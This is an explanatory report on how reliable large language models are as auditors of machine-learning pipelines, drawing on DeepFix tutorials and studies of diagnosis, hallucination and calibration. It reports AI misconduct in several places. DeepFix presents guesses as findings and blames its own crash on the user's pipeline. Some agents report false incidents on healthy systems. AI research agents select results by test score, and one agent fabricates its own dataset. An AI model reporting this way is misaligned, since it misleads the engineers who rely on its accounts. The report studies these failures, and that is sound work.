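# How reliable large language models are as auditors of machine-learning pipelines

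## What a language model does when it audits a machine-learning pipeline

A machine-learning pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw data into a working model. Engineers collect and clean data, split it into training and test sets, train a model, evaluate it, and serve it to users. Faults can enter at any step, and finding one usually takes an experienced person a long time. Some newer tools, called LLM auditors in this report, use a large language model (LLM) to do the search. An LLM auditor gives the LLM the pipeline's artifacts, such as code, logs, data statistics, test reports, and saved copies of the trained model (checkpoints). The LLM then writes a list of faults, likely causes, and fixes.

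Here is one common fault for each stage, with what an engineer might notice.

| Stage | A common fault | What the engineer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | A supplier switches a feed from monthly to weekly figures | Forecasts drop for no business reason |
| Preparing data | Code computes scaling averages over all the data, test rows included | Test scores come out slightly too good |
| Splitting | Scans of the same patient land in both training and test data | Test scores come out far too good |
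| Training | The learning rate is too high | The training error jumps about or stops falling |
| Evaluation | The team picks the best of many models by its test score | The chosen model does worse on new data |
| Serving | The live system computes an input differently from the training code | Predictions get worse after launch |

The right-hand column lists symptoms, and the middle column lists root causes, the faults that remove the symptoms when corrected. A symptom can appear far from its root cause. The mix-up of weekly and monthly figures, for example, happened at a large software company. Sales forecasts there suddenly fell well below historical values, and it took much investigation to trace the drop to an outside data provider.

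Any of these faults can occur without stopping the program. A silent fault produces wrong results but raises no error. Silent faults are the main reason to want an auditor, since a crash at least comes with an error message. The scaling averages, the shared patients and the choice by test score are also cases of data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches training or model selection and makes the measured performance better than it should be.

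The older way to look for such faults is the deterministic check, a test in ordinary code that always returns the same result for the same input. For instance, a check might compare the proportions of labels in the training and test data and fail if they differ by more than a threshold.

Scoring an auditor, whether it is a check, a language model or a person, requires cases where the faults are known. Recall is the share of real faults that the auditor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. Suppose 100 pipeline components include 10 faulty ones, and an auditor flags 8 of those 10 along with 9 of the 90 sound ones. Its precision is only 47% (8 of 17), despite a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, so an engineer who follows up its flags will find nothing wrong more than half the time. If recall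 and the false-positive rate stay the same, precision falls as faults become rarer.

Those rates usually describe detection, which means establishing that something is wrong. Diagnosis means naming the cause, and repair means proposing a change that removes it. Tools often deliver all three in one piece of text, but success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

An experiment on ordinary software shows how much repair depends on diagnosis. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) tested five repair agents (programs in which a language model edits code by itself) on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source projects. The agents worked with and without a diagnosis of the chain of causes behind each failure, and all five resolved significantly more issues with it. For every issue they resolved only without the diagnosis, they resolved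 about 11 only with it when running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and about 30 when running on Qwen3.5. The benefit disappeared when the researchers substituted the diagnosis of a different issue, so it came from the diagnosis's content and not merely from a longer prompt. A program, not a language model, produced the diagnoses by comparing passing and failing test runs, which took a median of 40 minutes of machine time per issue. Repair should depend on diagnosis in machine-learning pipelines too, but this method of diagnosis may not work there, because a silent fault offers no failing test to start from.

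Repairs also need to be evaluated separately, because a change can fix the reported fault and damage something else. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (2025) compared 16 ways of fixing deep-learning models and measured their effects on robustness, fairness and backward compatibility as well as on the fault itself. Diagnosis is hard to score because engineers can disagree about which fault is the cause. In the *Session 1 Opening Keynote* of a 2026 conference, the speaker reported that techniques for locating faults in deep-learning systems performed weakly and unevenly when scored against a single human-defined answer, and took this partly as a reason to doubt how researchers measure them.

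### DeepFix, step by step

*DeepFix* describes an auditor that attempts all three jobs in one run. Mamar Seydou and Sharma published the description in March 2026 and showed the tool that May at ICST, a software-testing conference. The auditor is a good example because its design is simple and some of its output is public.

The first stage of the run doesn't use a language model. The user supplies a training set, a test set and, optionally, a trained model. DeepFix then runs up to 80 tests (44 for tabular data, 19 for text and 17 for images) from Deepchecks, an open-source library for testing data and models. These tests are deterministic. Even a test that examines only a sample of the data can be repeatable. For example, *LabelDrift*, which checks label distributions in tabular data, draws its sample with a fixed random seed by default.

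Three analysis agents, each a language model with a set role and matching instructions, then work in parallel. One reads dataset statistics, one reads the Deepchecks report, and one reads the model checkpoint. The project's documentation, Delcaux Labs' *Agent System*, lists a fourth agent for training curves, which the published description does not count. Each agent returns findings with a severity, a confidence and recommendations. If one crashes or times out, the others continue and the user gets partial results.

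The last agent, the reasoning agent, combines the findings. It forms hypotheses about root causes, compares them with a knowledge base of best practices and past notes, and ranks them by severity and confidence. According to the documentation, its input is the other agents' results, so it works from summaries of the artifacts, and a mistake in a summary can carry over into the diagnosis. A typical analysis takes 30 to 60 seconds.

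Mamar Seydou and Sharma use the term "constrained evidence aggregation", which presumably means combining findings into one diagnosis under rules that limit which evidence counts and how to merge it. They do not spell out the rules. For example, they do not say whether two checks that measure nearly the same thing count once or twice, which matters in the tool's own showcase.

### The food-waste case

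Delcaux Labs' public tutorial *Computer vision* demonstrates Deepchecks on photographs of cafeteria meals and prints the output at length. It loads 375 images, 215 for training and 160 for testing, as an image-classification dataset and supplies no model. Deepchecks returned a label drift score of 0.92, against a threshold of 0.15, and found that 75% of the test labels did not occur in the training data. Several image properties also differed between the two sets, most of all the intensity of blue.

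DeepFix's top finding, rated high in severity, was a "critical data partitioning failure". The recommended action was to halt model development immediately and redo the split with stratified sampling, which gives both parts of the data the same mix of labels. The stated reason was that "severe label distribution mismatch and leakage" made any performance figure meaningless.

According to Deepchecks' *Drift User Guide*, the drift score is Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (the two sets have the same mix of labels) to 1 (they have no labels in common). For image classification, the check compares the number of images per class, according to Deepchecks' *Label Drift*. The score of 0.92 therefore means that the two sets barely overlap when the labels are treated as classes.

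DeepFix's output presents the 75% figure and Cramér's V as "combined evidence", but the two largely measure the same thing. If the 75% refers to images, then 120 of the 160 test photographs carry a label that no training photograph has. With two datasets, the textbook formula for Cramér's V is √(χ²/n), where χ² measures how far the counts depart from the same label mix in both datasets and n is the total number of images. Those 120 photographs are enough to keep V from falling below about 0.80, whatever the remaining labels are, though pooling rare labels or correcting for small samples would change that minimum.

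This is still serious, because a classifier cannot output a class that was absent from its training data. On this reading, no ordinary classifier could score above 25% on the test set. An engineer would want to know that before training anything, so the tool was right to put it at the top.

The model added the cause, the severity, the remedy and the word "leakage", none of which the checks contain. The Deepchecks guide instead recommends that people explore the data by hand to understand the root cause of a drift before deciding what to do.

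### A rival explanation

Someone may have botched the split, but the labels might also not be classes at all. The photographs almost certainly come from a public dataset described in Voxel51's *Dataset Card for Food Waste Dataset*, because that dataset has the same number of images and the same supplier, L. Stroetmann. For each meal, the dataset records the ingredients, the weight of each on the plate, the amount of food returned and the percentage wasted. The tutorial's code does not show which of these became the label.

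Suppose the label was the weight of food returned, in grams. If each weight is treated as a class, 143 and 144 are as unrelated as rice and fish, even though they are close as numbers, and an exact weight may occur only once in the dataset. Suppose also that 57% of the 375 images have a unique weight and the rest share theirs with exactly one other image. If the images are split at random into 215 for training and 160 for testing, on average about 75% of the test images will carry a label absent from training, and the textbook formula gives a drift score of about 0.88. These figures would look almost as alarming as the published ones, even though the split was fair. NannyML, which makes monitoring software, advises in *Univariate Drift Detection* against using the chi-squared statistic, on which Cramér's V builds, for variables with many distinct values unless the sample is very large, because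 false alarms are to be expected.

By default, the tabular version of the Deepchecks label check merges any label with under 1% of the samples into a class called "Other", which with 375 images means any label with fewer than four. If the image version does the same, all the weights that occur only once would fall into that class, and a random split would show hardly any drift. A drift score of 0.92 would then require repeated weights, such as the fixed portions of a canteen kitchen, with the portions from some days mostly in the training set and those from other days mostly in the test set. This explanation requires more specific conditions, but it is consistent with the quoted numbers.

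A more mundane explanation is also possible. The labels may be dishes, with different dishes served on different days, and someone may have split the photographs by date. The split may even have been deliberate, to test how a model performs on new dishes. It seems less likely that the two halves number their classes differently, since the tutorial's log shows the loader going through all 375 images to build a single label mapping.

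The remedy depends on the explanation. If the split was careless, stratified sampling fixes it. If the label is a weight, the user needs a regression model; stratified sampling would not help, because a value that occurs once cannot appear on both sides of the split. If the team split by date deliberately, redoing the split would remove the test they wanted. Printing twenty of the labels would take about a minute and would probably show which explanation is right.

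DeepFix's other high-severity finding also measures a difference without establishing its cause. The output attributes the colour differences to "systematic differences in image acquisition conditions", yet Voxel51 lists consistent lighting and background for this dataset. The food itself can also shift the colours of a photograph. Deepchecks gives almost exactly this example, in which a drift in brightness only means that people are eating more eggs. But the score for blue is 0.96 on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so the blue values of the two sets hardly overlap. Different food seems unlikely to cause a gap that wide. It could come from a loader that alters the colours of the training images only, as many do to make a model more robust.

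### Invented evidence and wrong inference

Leakage would mean that information from the test data had reached training, for example because the same photograph was in both sets. The quoted results contain no evidence of this, though they don't rule it out. If anything, the labels missing from training suggest too little overlap between the sets. Leakage would also raise the test score, whereas unseen classes would lower it.

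A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its input but presented as fact. Two kinds matter for an auditor. The model can invent evidence, such as a drift score that no check produced or a log line that does not exist, or it can draw a wrong or unsupported inference from real evidence, as with the "leakage" in the food-waste case. The two kinds need different defences. A short program can catch many invented figures by checking that every number in a diagnosis appears in the test report, but it would pass the food-waste diagnosis because 0.92 and 75% both appear there.

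The public tutorials contain more wrong inferences. In the food-waste run, the agent that reads dataset statistics failed "due to technical issues". DeepFix's final output reported this as a medium-severity finding about the user's work and advised building a comprehensive data validation pipeline. The tutorial's other two image runs, on object detection and segmentation, had the same failure and the same kind of finding. Three of the seven findings across these runs were therefore largely about DeepFix's own breakdown, and a user who followed the advice would be repairing a sound part of the pipeline.

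Delcaux Labs' tutorial *Tabular* uses the standard breast-cancer dataset that comes with scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. It splits the data at random, with stratification, and trains a model that reaches an AUC (a score on which 1 is perfect) above 0.99. DeepFix's output flags three highly predictive features as "potential data leakage". That is a reasonable possibility to raise, because a feature that predicts too well sometimes does contain the answer. But these features are measurements of cell nuclei from the tumour, so we would expect them to predict cancer. The output also lists the excellent performance itself as a medium-severity issue, on the ground that it "masks" underlying problems.

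One finding in that run is harder to classify. The output lists the absence of two attributes, `classes_` and `n_iter_`, from the model checkpoint as a high-severity obstacle to deployment. But scikit-learn creates both attributes when a model of this type is trained, and the tutorial's code trains it. DeepFix's summary of the model most likely omitted them. If so, the language model drew a reasonable inference from incomplete input rather than inventing the problem.

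The severity ratings do little to help a reader sort these findings. The segmentation run compared 48 images with 49 and found a label drift of 0.17, just over the threshold of 0.15. The output labels this drift "critical" and rates it high, the same as the score of 0.92. The printed results include no confidence figures, although the agents are supposed to return them.

### How far the authors have tested it

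Neither a few tutorial runs nor DeepFix's own validation can show how often the tool is wrong. The validation consisted of interviews, demonstrations and one industrial project, which can show that engineers find the output readable and useful. It did not test DeepFix on pipelines with known faults, so it yields no recall, precision or false-positive rate.

Mamar Seydou and Sharma planned to add a user study and ablations, which remove one part of a system and measure what changes. Running the tool without the knowledge base, or without the reasoning agent, would show whether those parts improve the diagnosis or only its wording. A user study could show whether engineers who read the output find the real fault sooner. Neither the ablations nor the user study seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Mamar Seydou and Sharma say that validation by a human is necessary.

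## Why the stated root cause can be confident and wrong

In the food-waste case, DeepFix reported real evidence but presented a guess about the cause as a finding. Some reasons for such errors are inherent to diagnosis and would affect a human engineer too. Others come from how developers train and score language models.

### One symptom, several causes

Diagnosis works backwards from an effect to its cause, and most effects have more than one possible cause. Suppose a model's predictions get worse after launch. The live system may compute an input differently from the training code, the users may have changed, or the team may have chosen a model that was merely lucky on the test set. Bayes' rule shows how much the symptom can help. For two possible causes A and B,

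P(A | symptom) / P(B | symptom) = [P(symptom | A) / P(symptom | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

If A and B produce the symptom equally often, the first factor on the right is 1 and the symptom doesn't change the odds. An auditor can then rank A above B only because A is more common in general, and a language model's estimate of how common a cause is comes largely from public text. Telling the two causes apart requires an observation that is expected if A is the cause but not if B is, such as the printed labels in the food-waste case.

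Even a clear error message can leave the cause uncertain, and a silent fault provides even less evidence. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026) studies how language models diagnose Wi-Fi problems from recorded network traffic. In one of its examples, a server rejects an invalid password. The error message doesn't show whether the password is wrong on the user's device or on the server, and the two need different repairs.

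### When the deciding evidence is missing

To join a protected Wi-Fi network, a device exchanges four messages with the access point. One of the recordings ended after the second message, and a human expert called it inconclusive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 concluded from the missing third message that the access point had rejected the device for an incorrect passphrase. An engineer who believed this would start troubleshooting a passphrase that may be correct.

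Another recording lacked the third message but contained the fourth, which means the exchange succeeded and the recorder probably missed a packet. In one reading of the recording, the model described the missing message as if it were there. In another, it noticed the gap but wrongly concluded that the exchange had failed.

Similar gaps occur in machine-learning pipelines when a log stops early or a summary leaves something out. This probably explains why DeepFix reported two attributes missing from a checkpoint. Sometimes the missing information is local knowledge that no artifact contains, which is the reason to give the auditor a knowledge base.

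### Why a model guesses

An auditor without enough evidence to identify the root cause could say so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual ways of training and testing language models discourage them from saying when they lack evidence.

Their argument begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare writing valid statements with the easier task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting, because one can count a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. So if the sorting is hard, the writing must go wrong as well. Kalai and colleagues prove that

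error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − two correction terms.

One correction is small when a question has far more wrong answers than right ones, and the other is small when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, as they tend to after pretraining. The result is simpler for arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

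Many facts about a company's pipeline, such as which supplier changed a feed in March, are arbitrary in this sense, and most appear in no training text. But the result only concerns what a model has to recall, so it matters less when the auditor's input contains the facts. Kalai and colleagues also point out that hallucination isn't inevitable, since a system could answer the questions it has answers to and otherwise say "I don't know".

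The second half of the argument is about why later training doesn't produce such a system. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is always at least as good. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper give no credit for admitting ignorance, including SWE-bench, the source of the repair tasks described earlier. Suppose an auditor gives three possible causes probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. Under this scoring, it gets the highest expected score by naming the first cause, even though that cause is probably wrong.

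Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point and a guess with a 40% chance of being right scores −0.2 on average, so the auditor does better to abstain. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A team could set its auditor's threshold according to how much time a false lead wastes.

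Training experiments on short factual questions support the idea that scoring affects how often a model guesses. In *KARL* (2026), rewarding only right answers made models more accurate but stopped them from abstaining at all. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that counts an admission of uncertainty as highly as a right answer. A model with 8 billion parameters trained this way declined 55% of the questions in one set, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" can cut wrong answers without badly hurting performance. The right balance can be hard to find, however, and in *KARL* abstention also collapsed under a fixed scheme of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A separate test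 is needed to show whether a model trained to decline factual questions would also decline to name a root cause that the evidence doesn't support.

According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so models learn to write confidently and fluently.

### Settling on an early hypothesis

A language model generates each part of its answer based on the text before it. If it writes early on that memory is the problem, the rest of the answer may well elaborate on memory. If the model can call tools, its first diagnosis also influences which evidence it retrieves, so it may never retrieve evidence for another cause. Fixing on one explanation too early is called anchoring.

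*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell et al., 2026) measured anchoring and 15 other reasoning failures in language models diagnosing faults in cloud software. It used two public datasets of faults injected into applications built from microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. A fault in one service can set off alerts in others, far from the cause. Dataset A has 152 faults of 5 types in a system with 24 components, and Dataset B has 148 faults of 15 types in a system with 60.

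The researchers simplified the task as much as they could. They used conventional programs to turn the raw records into a list of alerts, and they mapped the system's components and connections. Each case had exactly one fault. The model had to give three ranked hypotheses, each with a faulty component, a type of fault, the path by which the fault spread, and a justification.

They tested six open models, ranging from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Command R+ with 104 billion, in three workflows:

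- **Straight-Shot:** the model reads the alerts and the whole map and answers in one pass.
- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and calling simple tools that look up components, connections and alerts.
- **Plan-and-Execute:** the model writes a plan, carries it out with the same tools, and revises it along the way.

One of the six models, a version of DeepSeek-R1, ran only in Straight-Shot because it could not call tools. The experiment took 48,000 runs and 228 days of computing time. This table compares the best result of any model and workflow with random guessing.

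| What the model got right | A: best | A: random | B: best | B: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component, first hypothesis | 36% | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| Fault type, first hypothesis | 42% | 20% | 10% | 7% |
| Both, first hypothesis | 31% | 2% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Component, any of three | 52% | 30% | 33% | 5% |
| Fault type, any of three | 73% | 60% | 25% | 20% |
| Both, any of three | 36% | 6% | 9% | 0.4% |

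The models' complete hypotheses were right far more often than chance, so they clearly extracted some information from the alerts. But even with three attempts, the best of them failed to give a complete and correct hypothesis for 64% of the faults in dataset A and 91% in dataset B. The models were especially poor at naming the type of fault, where the best result on dataset B was only five percentage points above guessing. The table also overstates the models' typical performance, because each figure is the best of 16 combinations of model and workflow.

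Tools did not reliably help. On dataset A, Llama 3.2 included the right component among its three hypotheses in 31% of Straight-Shot runs, 23% of ReAct runs and 5% of Plan-and-Execute runs. With tools, the larger Llama 3.3 gave explanations that fitted the system better but were not right more often. The share of its runs with a path that exists in the system rose from 61% in Straight-Shot to 78% in Plan-and-Execute, but its complete hypotheses were right 29% of the time in both.

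Extra evidence also sometimes reduced accuracy. The models were often more accurate without the traces, which record calls between services. They tended to concentrate on those calls and overlook other connections, such as which services run on the same machine. But leaving out the metrics usually made the models worse at finding the faulty component, by 7 to 15 percentage points.

### Sixteen ways to reason badly

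Riddell and colleagues developed their list of failures by reading 170 outputs. They then had GPT-5 label 3,073 runs. Two of the researchers checked 30 of those runs and found the labels reliable. The table gives an example of each failure and the percentage of runs in which GPT-5 found it.

| Failure | Example | Straight-Shot | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | Cites a real alert that fits other causes equally well | 85 | 85 | 70 |
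| Unsupported causal link | Blames a machine's disk for delays in a service that runs elsewhere | 84 | 73 | 60 |
| Fabricated evidence | Cites a disk alert that does not exist | 52 | 44 | 45 |
| Unjustified precision | Blames one copy of a service when the alerts concern all copies | 38 | 29 | 24 |
| Misread metric | Takes falling memory use as a sign of high memory use | 31 | 28 | 30 |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | Investigates one copy of a service although another raised the same alerts earlier | 28 | 36 | 34 |
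| Wrong order of events | Blames a backup that began at 12:20 for trouble that began at 12:15 | 26 | 23 | 16 |
| Contradiction | Reports no server errors, then several | 15 | 15 | 28 |
| Blaming the messenger | Blames the service that logged an error in another service | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| Invalid inference | Concludes from one failed login that the whole service is down | 12 | 21 | 20 |
| Arithmetic error | Reports a 200% rise in errors when the rise was 20% | 5 | 1 | 5 |
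| Anchoring | Settles on memory and never considers the network or disk | 4 | 24 | 18 |
| Excessive speculation | Theorises about the system's layout without looking it up | 0 | 22 | 21 |
| Failure to update | Still blames a cache after a tool shows it is normal | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| Repetition | Begins reply after reply with the same plan | 0 | 25 | 26 |
| Imagined tool results | Assumes what a log would show, then cites it as fact | 0 | 7 | 6 |

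A model that answers in one pass has little opportunity to repeat itself or ignore a later result, so the low figures for Straight-Shot at the bottom of the table don't mean it is the safer workflow.

Anchoring, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update predict a wrong answer better than the most common failures do. Each was associated with a drop in accuracy of at least 15 percentage points, and of at least 45% in relative terms. These are correlations, and a difficult fault could cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer. Even so, they suggest a limit to automatic checking. A program that confirms that every cited alert exists would catch a failure present in about half the runs, but it would miss all four of these warning signs.

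Oddly, runs marked as having insufficient evidence were right somewhat more often than runs without that mark. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to their scoring. The model had to give three hypotheses even if it had only one good idea, and a weak third hypothesis was enough for the whole run to be marked, even if the first was right.

The six models are smaller and older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to what a current auditor would achieve, but the kinds of failure may persist. Errors specific to diagnosis, such as misreading a metric or blaming the component that reported the problem, varied little between the models tested, which suggests that size alone doesn't eliminate them, at least up to 104 billion parameters. These errors don't depend on microservices, so a model could as easily misread a validation curve or blame the monitoring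 job that first reported a drop in accuracy. The percentages may differ a lot, though, because a machine-learning pipeline seldom comes with a list of alerts and a map of everything that could have caused them.

### A wrong diagnosis that scores well

On 18 July 2022, Google's customers could not attach files to support cases for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) includes a language model's diagnosis of the incident, which was that the file upload function had failed, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database".

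The first half of this diagnosis restates the symptom and the second half lists parts that many web services have, although it sounds like an engineer's work. It doesn't mention the load balancer or a configuration change. The proposed remedy was to identify the root cause, implement a fix, keep users informed and hold a review afterwards, which would suit almost any incident.

The diagnosis still scored high on the usual automatic metrics, which compare the wording of an answer with that of a reference. For example, suppose the reference is "File uploads failed because of a load balancer change."

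| Diagnosis | Is the cause right? | Words shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| File uploads failed because of a database fault. | No | 6 of 9 |
| Engineers altered the load balancer, so users could not attach documents. | Yes | 2 of 9 |

Tran and colleagues explain that root-cause descriptions often have the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. The incident summary already contains A, so a model can copy it and match much of the wording of the correct description while getting B wrong.

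Scores that compare meaning instead of exact words reduce this problem but do not remove it. Henry and colleagues point out that "the four-way handshake completed" and "the four-way handshake was interrupted" may get a high similarity score because both are about the same topic. Tran and colleagues used one such score, BERTScore, to test eight models on incidents from five providers. The top-ranked diagnoses scored between about 77 and 82 across all the models and providers.

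Tran and colleagues checked by hand the root causes that GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 proposed for 125 incidents. Only 26.4% of the 375 diagnoses were correct, and 7 matched the reference precisely. The models declined to name a cause in only 16 cases. The annotators attributed 84 of the failures to hallucination and 73 to faulty reasoning, but another 103 fitted none of their categories.

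These models are also behind the current leaders, and they were given only a title and a short summary, from which the researchers had removed anything that gave the cause away. In many cases the evidence needed to find the cause was probably missing, so an auditor with access to code and data should be right more than 26.4% of the time. It is more worrying for auditing that the models named a cause in 96% of cases despite having so little evidence. The problem with the scores applies fully to machine-learning pipelines, because it depends on how people write about causes and not on the system that failed. A published similarity score is therefore weak evidence that an auditor finds root causes.

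### Asking for the cause of a fault that does not exist

Instructions that presuppose a fault can mislead an auditor, as the question "Why did the model's accuracy fall?" would if the accuracy had not fallen. The prompt in the microservice experiment presupposed a fault because it required three root causes and did not allow the answer "none".

*PhantomBench* (2026) measures how readily language models answer questions about concepts that don't exist. Models treat these invented concepts much like rare ones, and they are known to fabricate more about concepts that appeared less often in their training text. By analogy, a model may be more likely to accept a false premise about an obscure in-house pipeline than about a famous dataset. This is a conjecture, because explaining an invented concept is a different task from concluding that a real system has no fault.

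A case from Henry and colleagues is closer to auditing. A device tried to look up a web address over an encrypted connection, got no reply, then tried the ordinary way and succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 concluded that the lookup had failed. Every packet it cited was real, but the second attempt had given the user what they needed. In the case of the recording that ended early, the researchers suspect that the model was influenced by knowing the recordings were for troubleshooting. The same could be true here.

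They cannot say how often this happens, because every recording in their evaluation contained a confirmed fault. The microservice datasets and the cloud incident reports have the same limitation. Allowing the model to answer "no issue found" or "insufficient evidence" is an obvious remedy, but the model may then give those answers when there is a fault. Sonnet had both options in the Wi-Fi tests and chose one of them in 22 of 104 cases, although all 104 involved a real fault.

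In the most direct test, Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, ran four AI agents on a demonstration application with 24 microservices, sometimes with an injected fault and sometimes without one. Some agents reported incidents even when the system was healthy. When given access to Causely, a commercial product that supplies a model of the system and its likely causes of failure, one agent stopped reporting these false incidents and another reported them half as often. The study had only 72 runs, and its authors work for the company that sells Causely, so it is better evidence that agents report false incidents than that Causely prevents them.

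The same tests showed that a healthy system can be harder to diagnose than a faulty one. Without Causely, Claude Code took an average of 348 seconds per question on the healthy system, 3.8 times as long as on the faulty one, and used 7.2 times as much text. A plausible reason is that an agent can stop searching when it finds a fault, but has no clear point at which to stop if there isn't one. If it keeps looking, it will eventually find something unusual and may report it. DeepFix may have done this on a machine-learning pipeline when it reported excellent performance as a problem in the breast-cancer run.

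### What a stated confidence is worth

If auditors were less confident when they were wrong, engineers could ignore the diagnoses given with low confidence. One requirement for this is calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines calibration to mean that, among all answers given with confidence p, a fraction p should be correct, so 80% of the diagnoses an auditor gives with 80% confidence should be right.

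To be useful, an auditor's confidence must not only be calibrated but also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An auditor that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot help anyone choose which diagnoses to check. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) gives the example of a model that states 80% every time and whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. Its calibration error would be zero by a standard measure, although anyone who knew the pattern could predict every mistake.

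In the Wi-Fi study, stated confidence did badly on this second requirement. The model gave a confidence of exactly 0.95 in 71% of cases, whether the case was easy or hard. Henry and colleagues measured how well the confidence separated cases that needed review from those that did not, and it scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They judged correctness by whether the model picked out the right packets, so the score concerns the evidence more than the final diagnosis. Still, they advise against using self-reported confidence for any decision.

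*ARGUS* (2026) reports a similar problem with a tool that diagnoses incidents in Kubernetes (software for running programs across many machines). In a prototype, the language model stated its own confidence, which was uncalibrated and changed between runs of the same scenario. The paper replaces it with a label that ordinary code computes from the numbers of successful tool calls and other contributing sources. The same investigation record always produces the same label, but the label measures how thorough the investigation was, and a thorough investigation can still reach the wrong conclusion.

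*From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) found that models answering questions about software development were right more often when they stated higher confidence, though all of them were overconfident. These questions tested knowledge, which is easier to check than a root cause.

An average can also hide overconfidence in the cases that matter most. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was slightly underconfident overall. In most conditions it was always right and stated a confidence between 75% and 85%. But when a patient had signs of both Alzheimer's disease and depression, and some of the information conflicted, its accuracy fell to 44% (four of nine trials) while its average confidence was still 73%. With so few trials, the exact figures mean little, but the pattern would be worrying in an auditor because the model's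 confidence barely fell when two causes could explain the same symptoms.

The training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant may cause part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements by OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may differ.

It makes sense to treat a model's stated confidence about a machine-learning pipeline as unproven until someone compares it with known faults. DeepFix ranks its hypotheses partly by confidence, and without such a comparison its users can't tell whether the top hypothesis is more likely to be right than the second.

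## How often auditors miss faults and flag sound work

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested an auditor on machine-learning projects that AI systems had carried out from start to finish. The auditor read code and logs, as a company's auditor would, so the results should apply to company pipelines better than those from cloud services.

The two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, use language models to plan experiments, run them and write a paper. Luo and colleagues gave both the task of learning a hidden rule that separates accepted from rejected sequences of coloured shapes. They invented the task, so no model could have seen the answer during training. They then assembled 200 projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. The faults were choosing easy benchmarks, data leakage, reporting only flattering metrics,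 and post-hoc selection, which means running many experiments but reporting the one with the best test score.

Both systems were prone to post-hoc selection. In one experiment, the researchers rearranged five sets of results so that the set with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 picked that set in 49% of trials, but never picked it when the test scores agreed with the training and validation scores. Neither system trained on test data, so the researchers planted leaks by editing the code of existing projects to include the test set in the training set, and changed the logs to match. They also planted cases of metric misuse.

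The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2025. It received the task description, the finished paper and a checklist for one fault, then answered yes or no and gave a reason. In a second condition, it also received the code and logs.

| Fault | Recall, paper alone | Recall, with code and logs | False-positive rate, paper alone | False-positive rate, with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
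| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

Overall accuracy rose from 51%, about chance, to 74%. For leakage, the auditor with only the paper did worse than chance, flagging a larger share of the sound projects than of the leaking ones.

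### Why code and logs help

The code determines which rows reach the training set, and the logs record every experiment, including those the paper leaves out. In one run, Agent Laboratory made up its own dataset to save time, and nobody could have discovered this from its paper.

The same may be true of the planted leaks, because Luo and colleagues describe changing the code and logs but not the paper. If so, the paper contained no trace of the fault, and the extra artifacts helped more than they would with a fault that the paper hints at. Leakage can sometimes be detected from a paper. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), several models agreed that the evaluation in a published gesture-recognition study could not show how well its system would work on new people. That test covered only one study, which had a known flaw, so it provides no false-positive rate.

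Giving the auditor code and logs did not reduce its false alarms about post-hoc selection. The published prompt for that fault ends by asking whether the paper involves data leakage, which is presumably a copying error. If the auditor received that same wording, its results for post-hoc selection may be too low.

The test was easier than real auditing because the auditor knew which fault to look for and the planted leaks were blatant. Luo and colleagues scored only the yes-or-no answer, so the results measure detection but not diagnosis. Newer models would probably do better.

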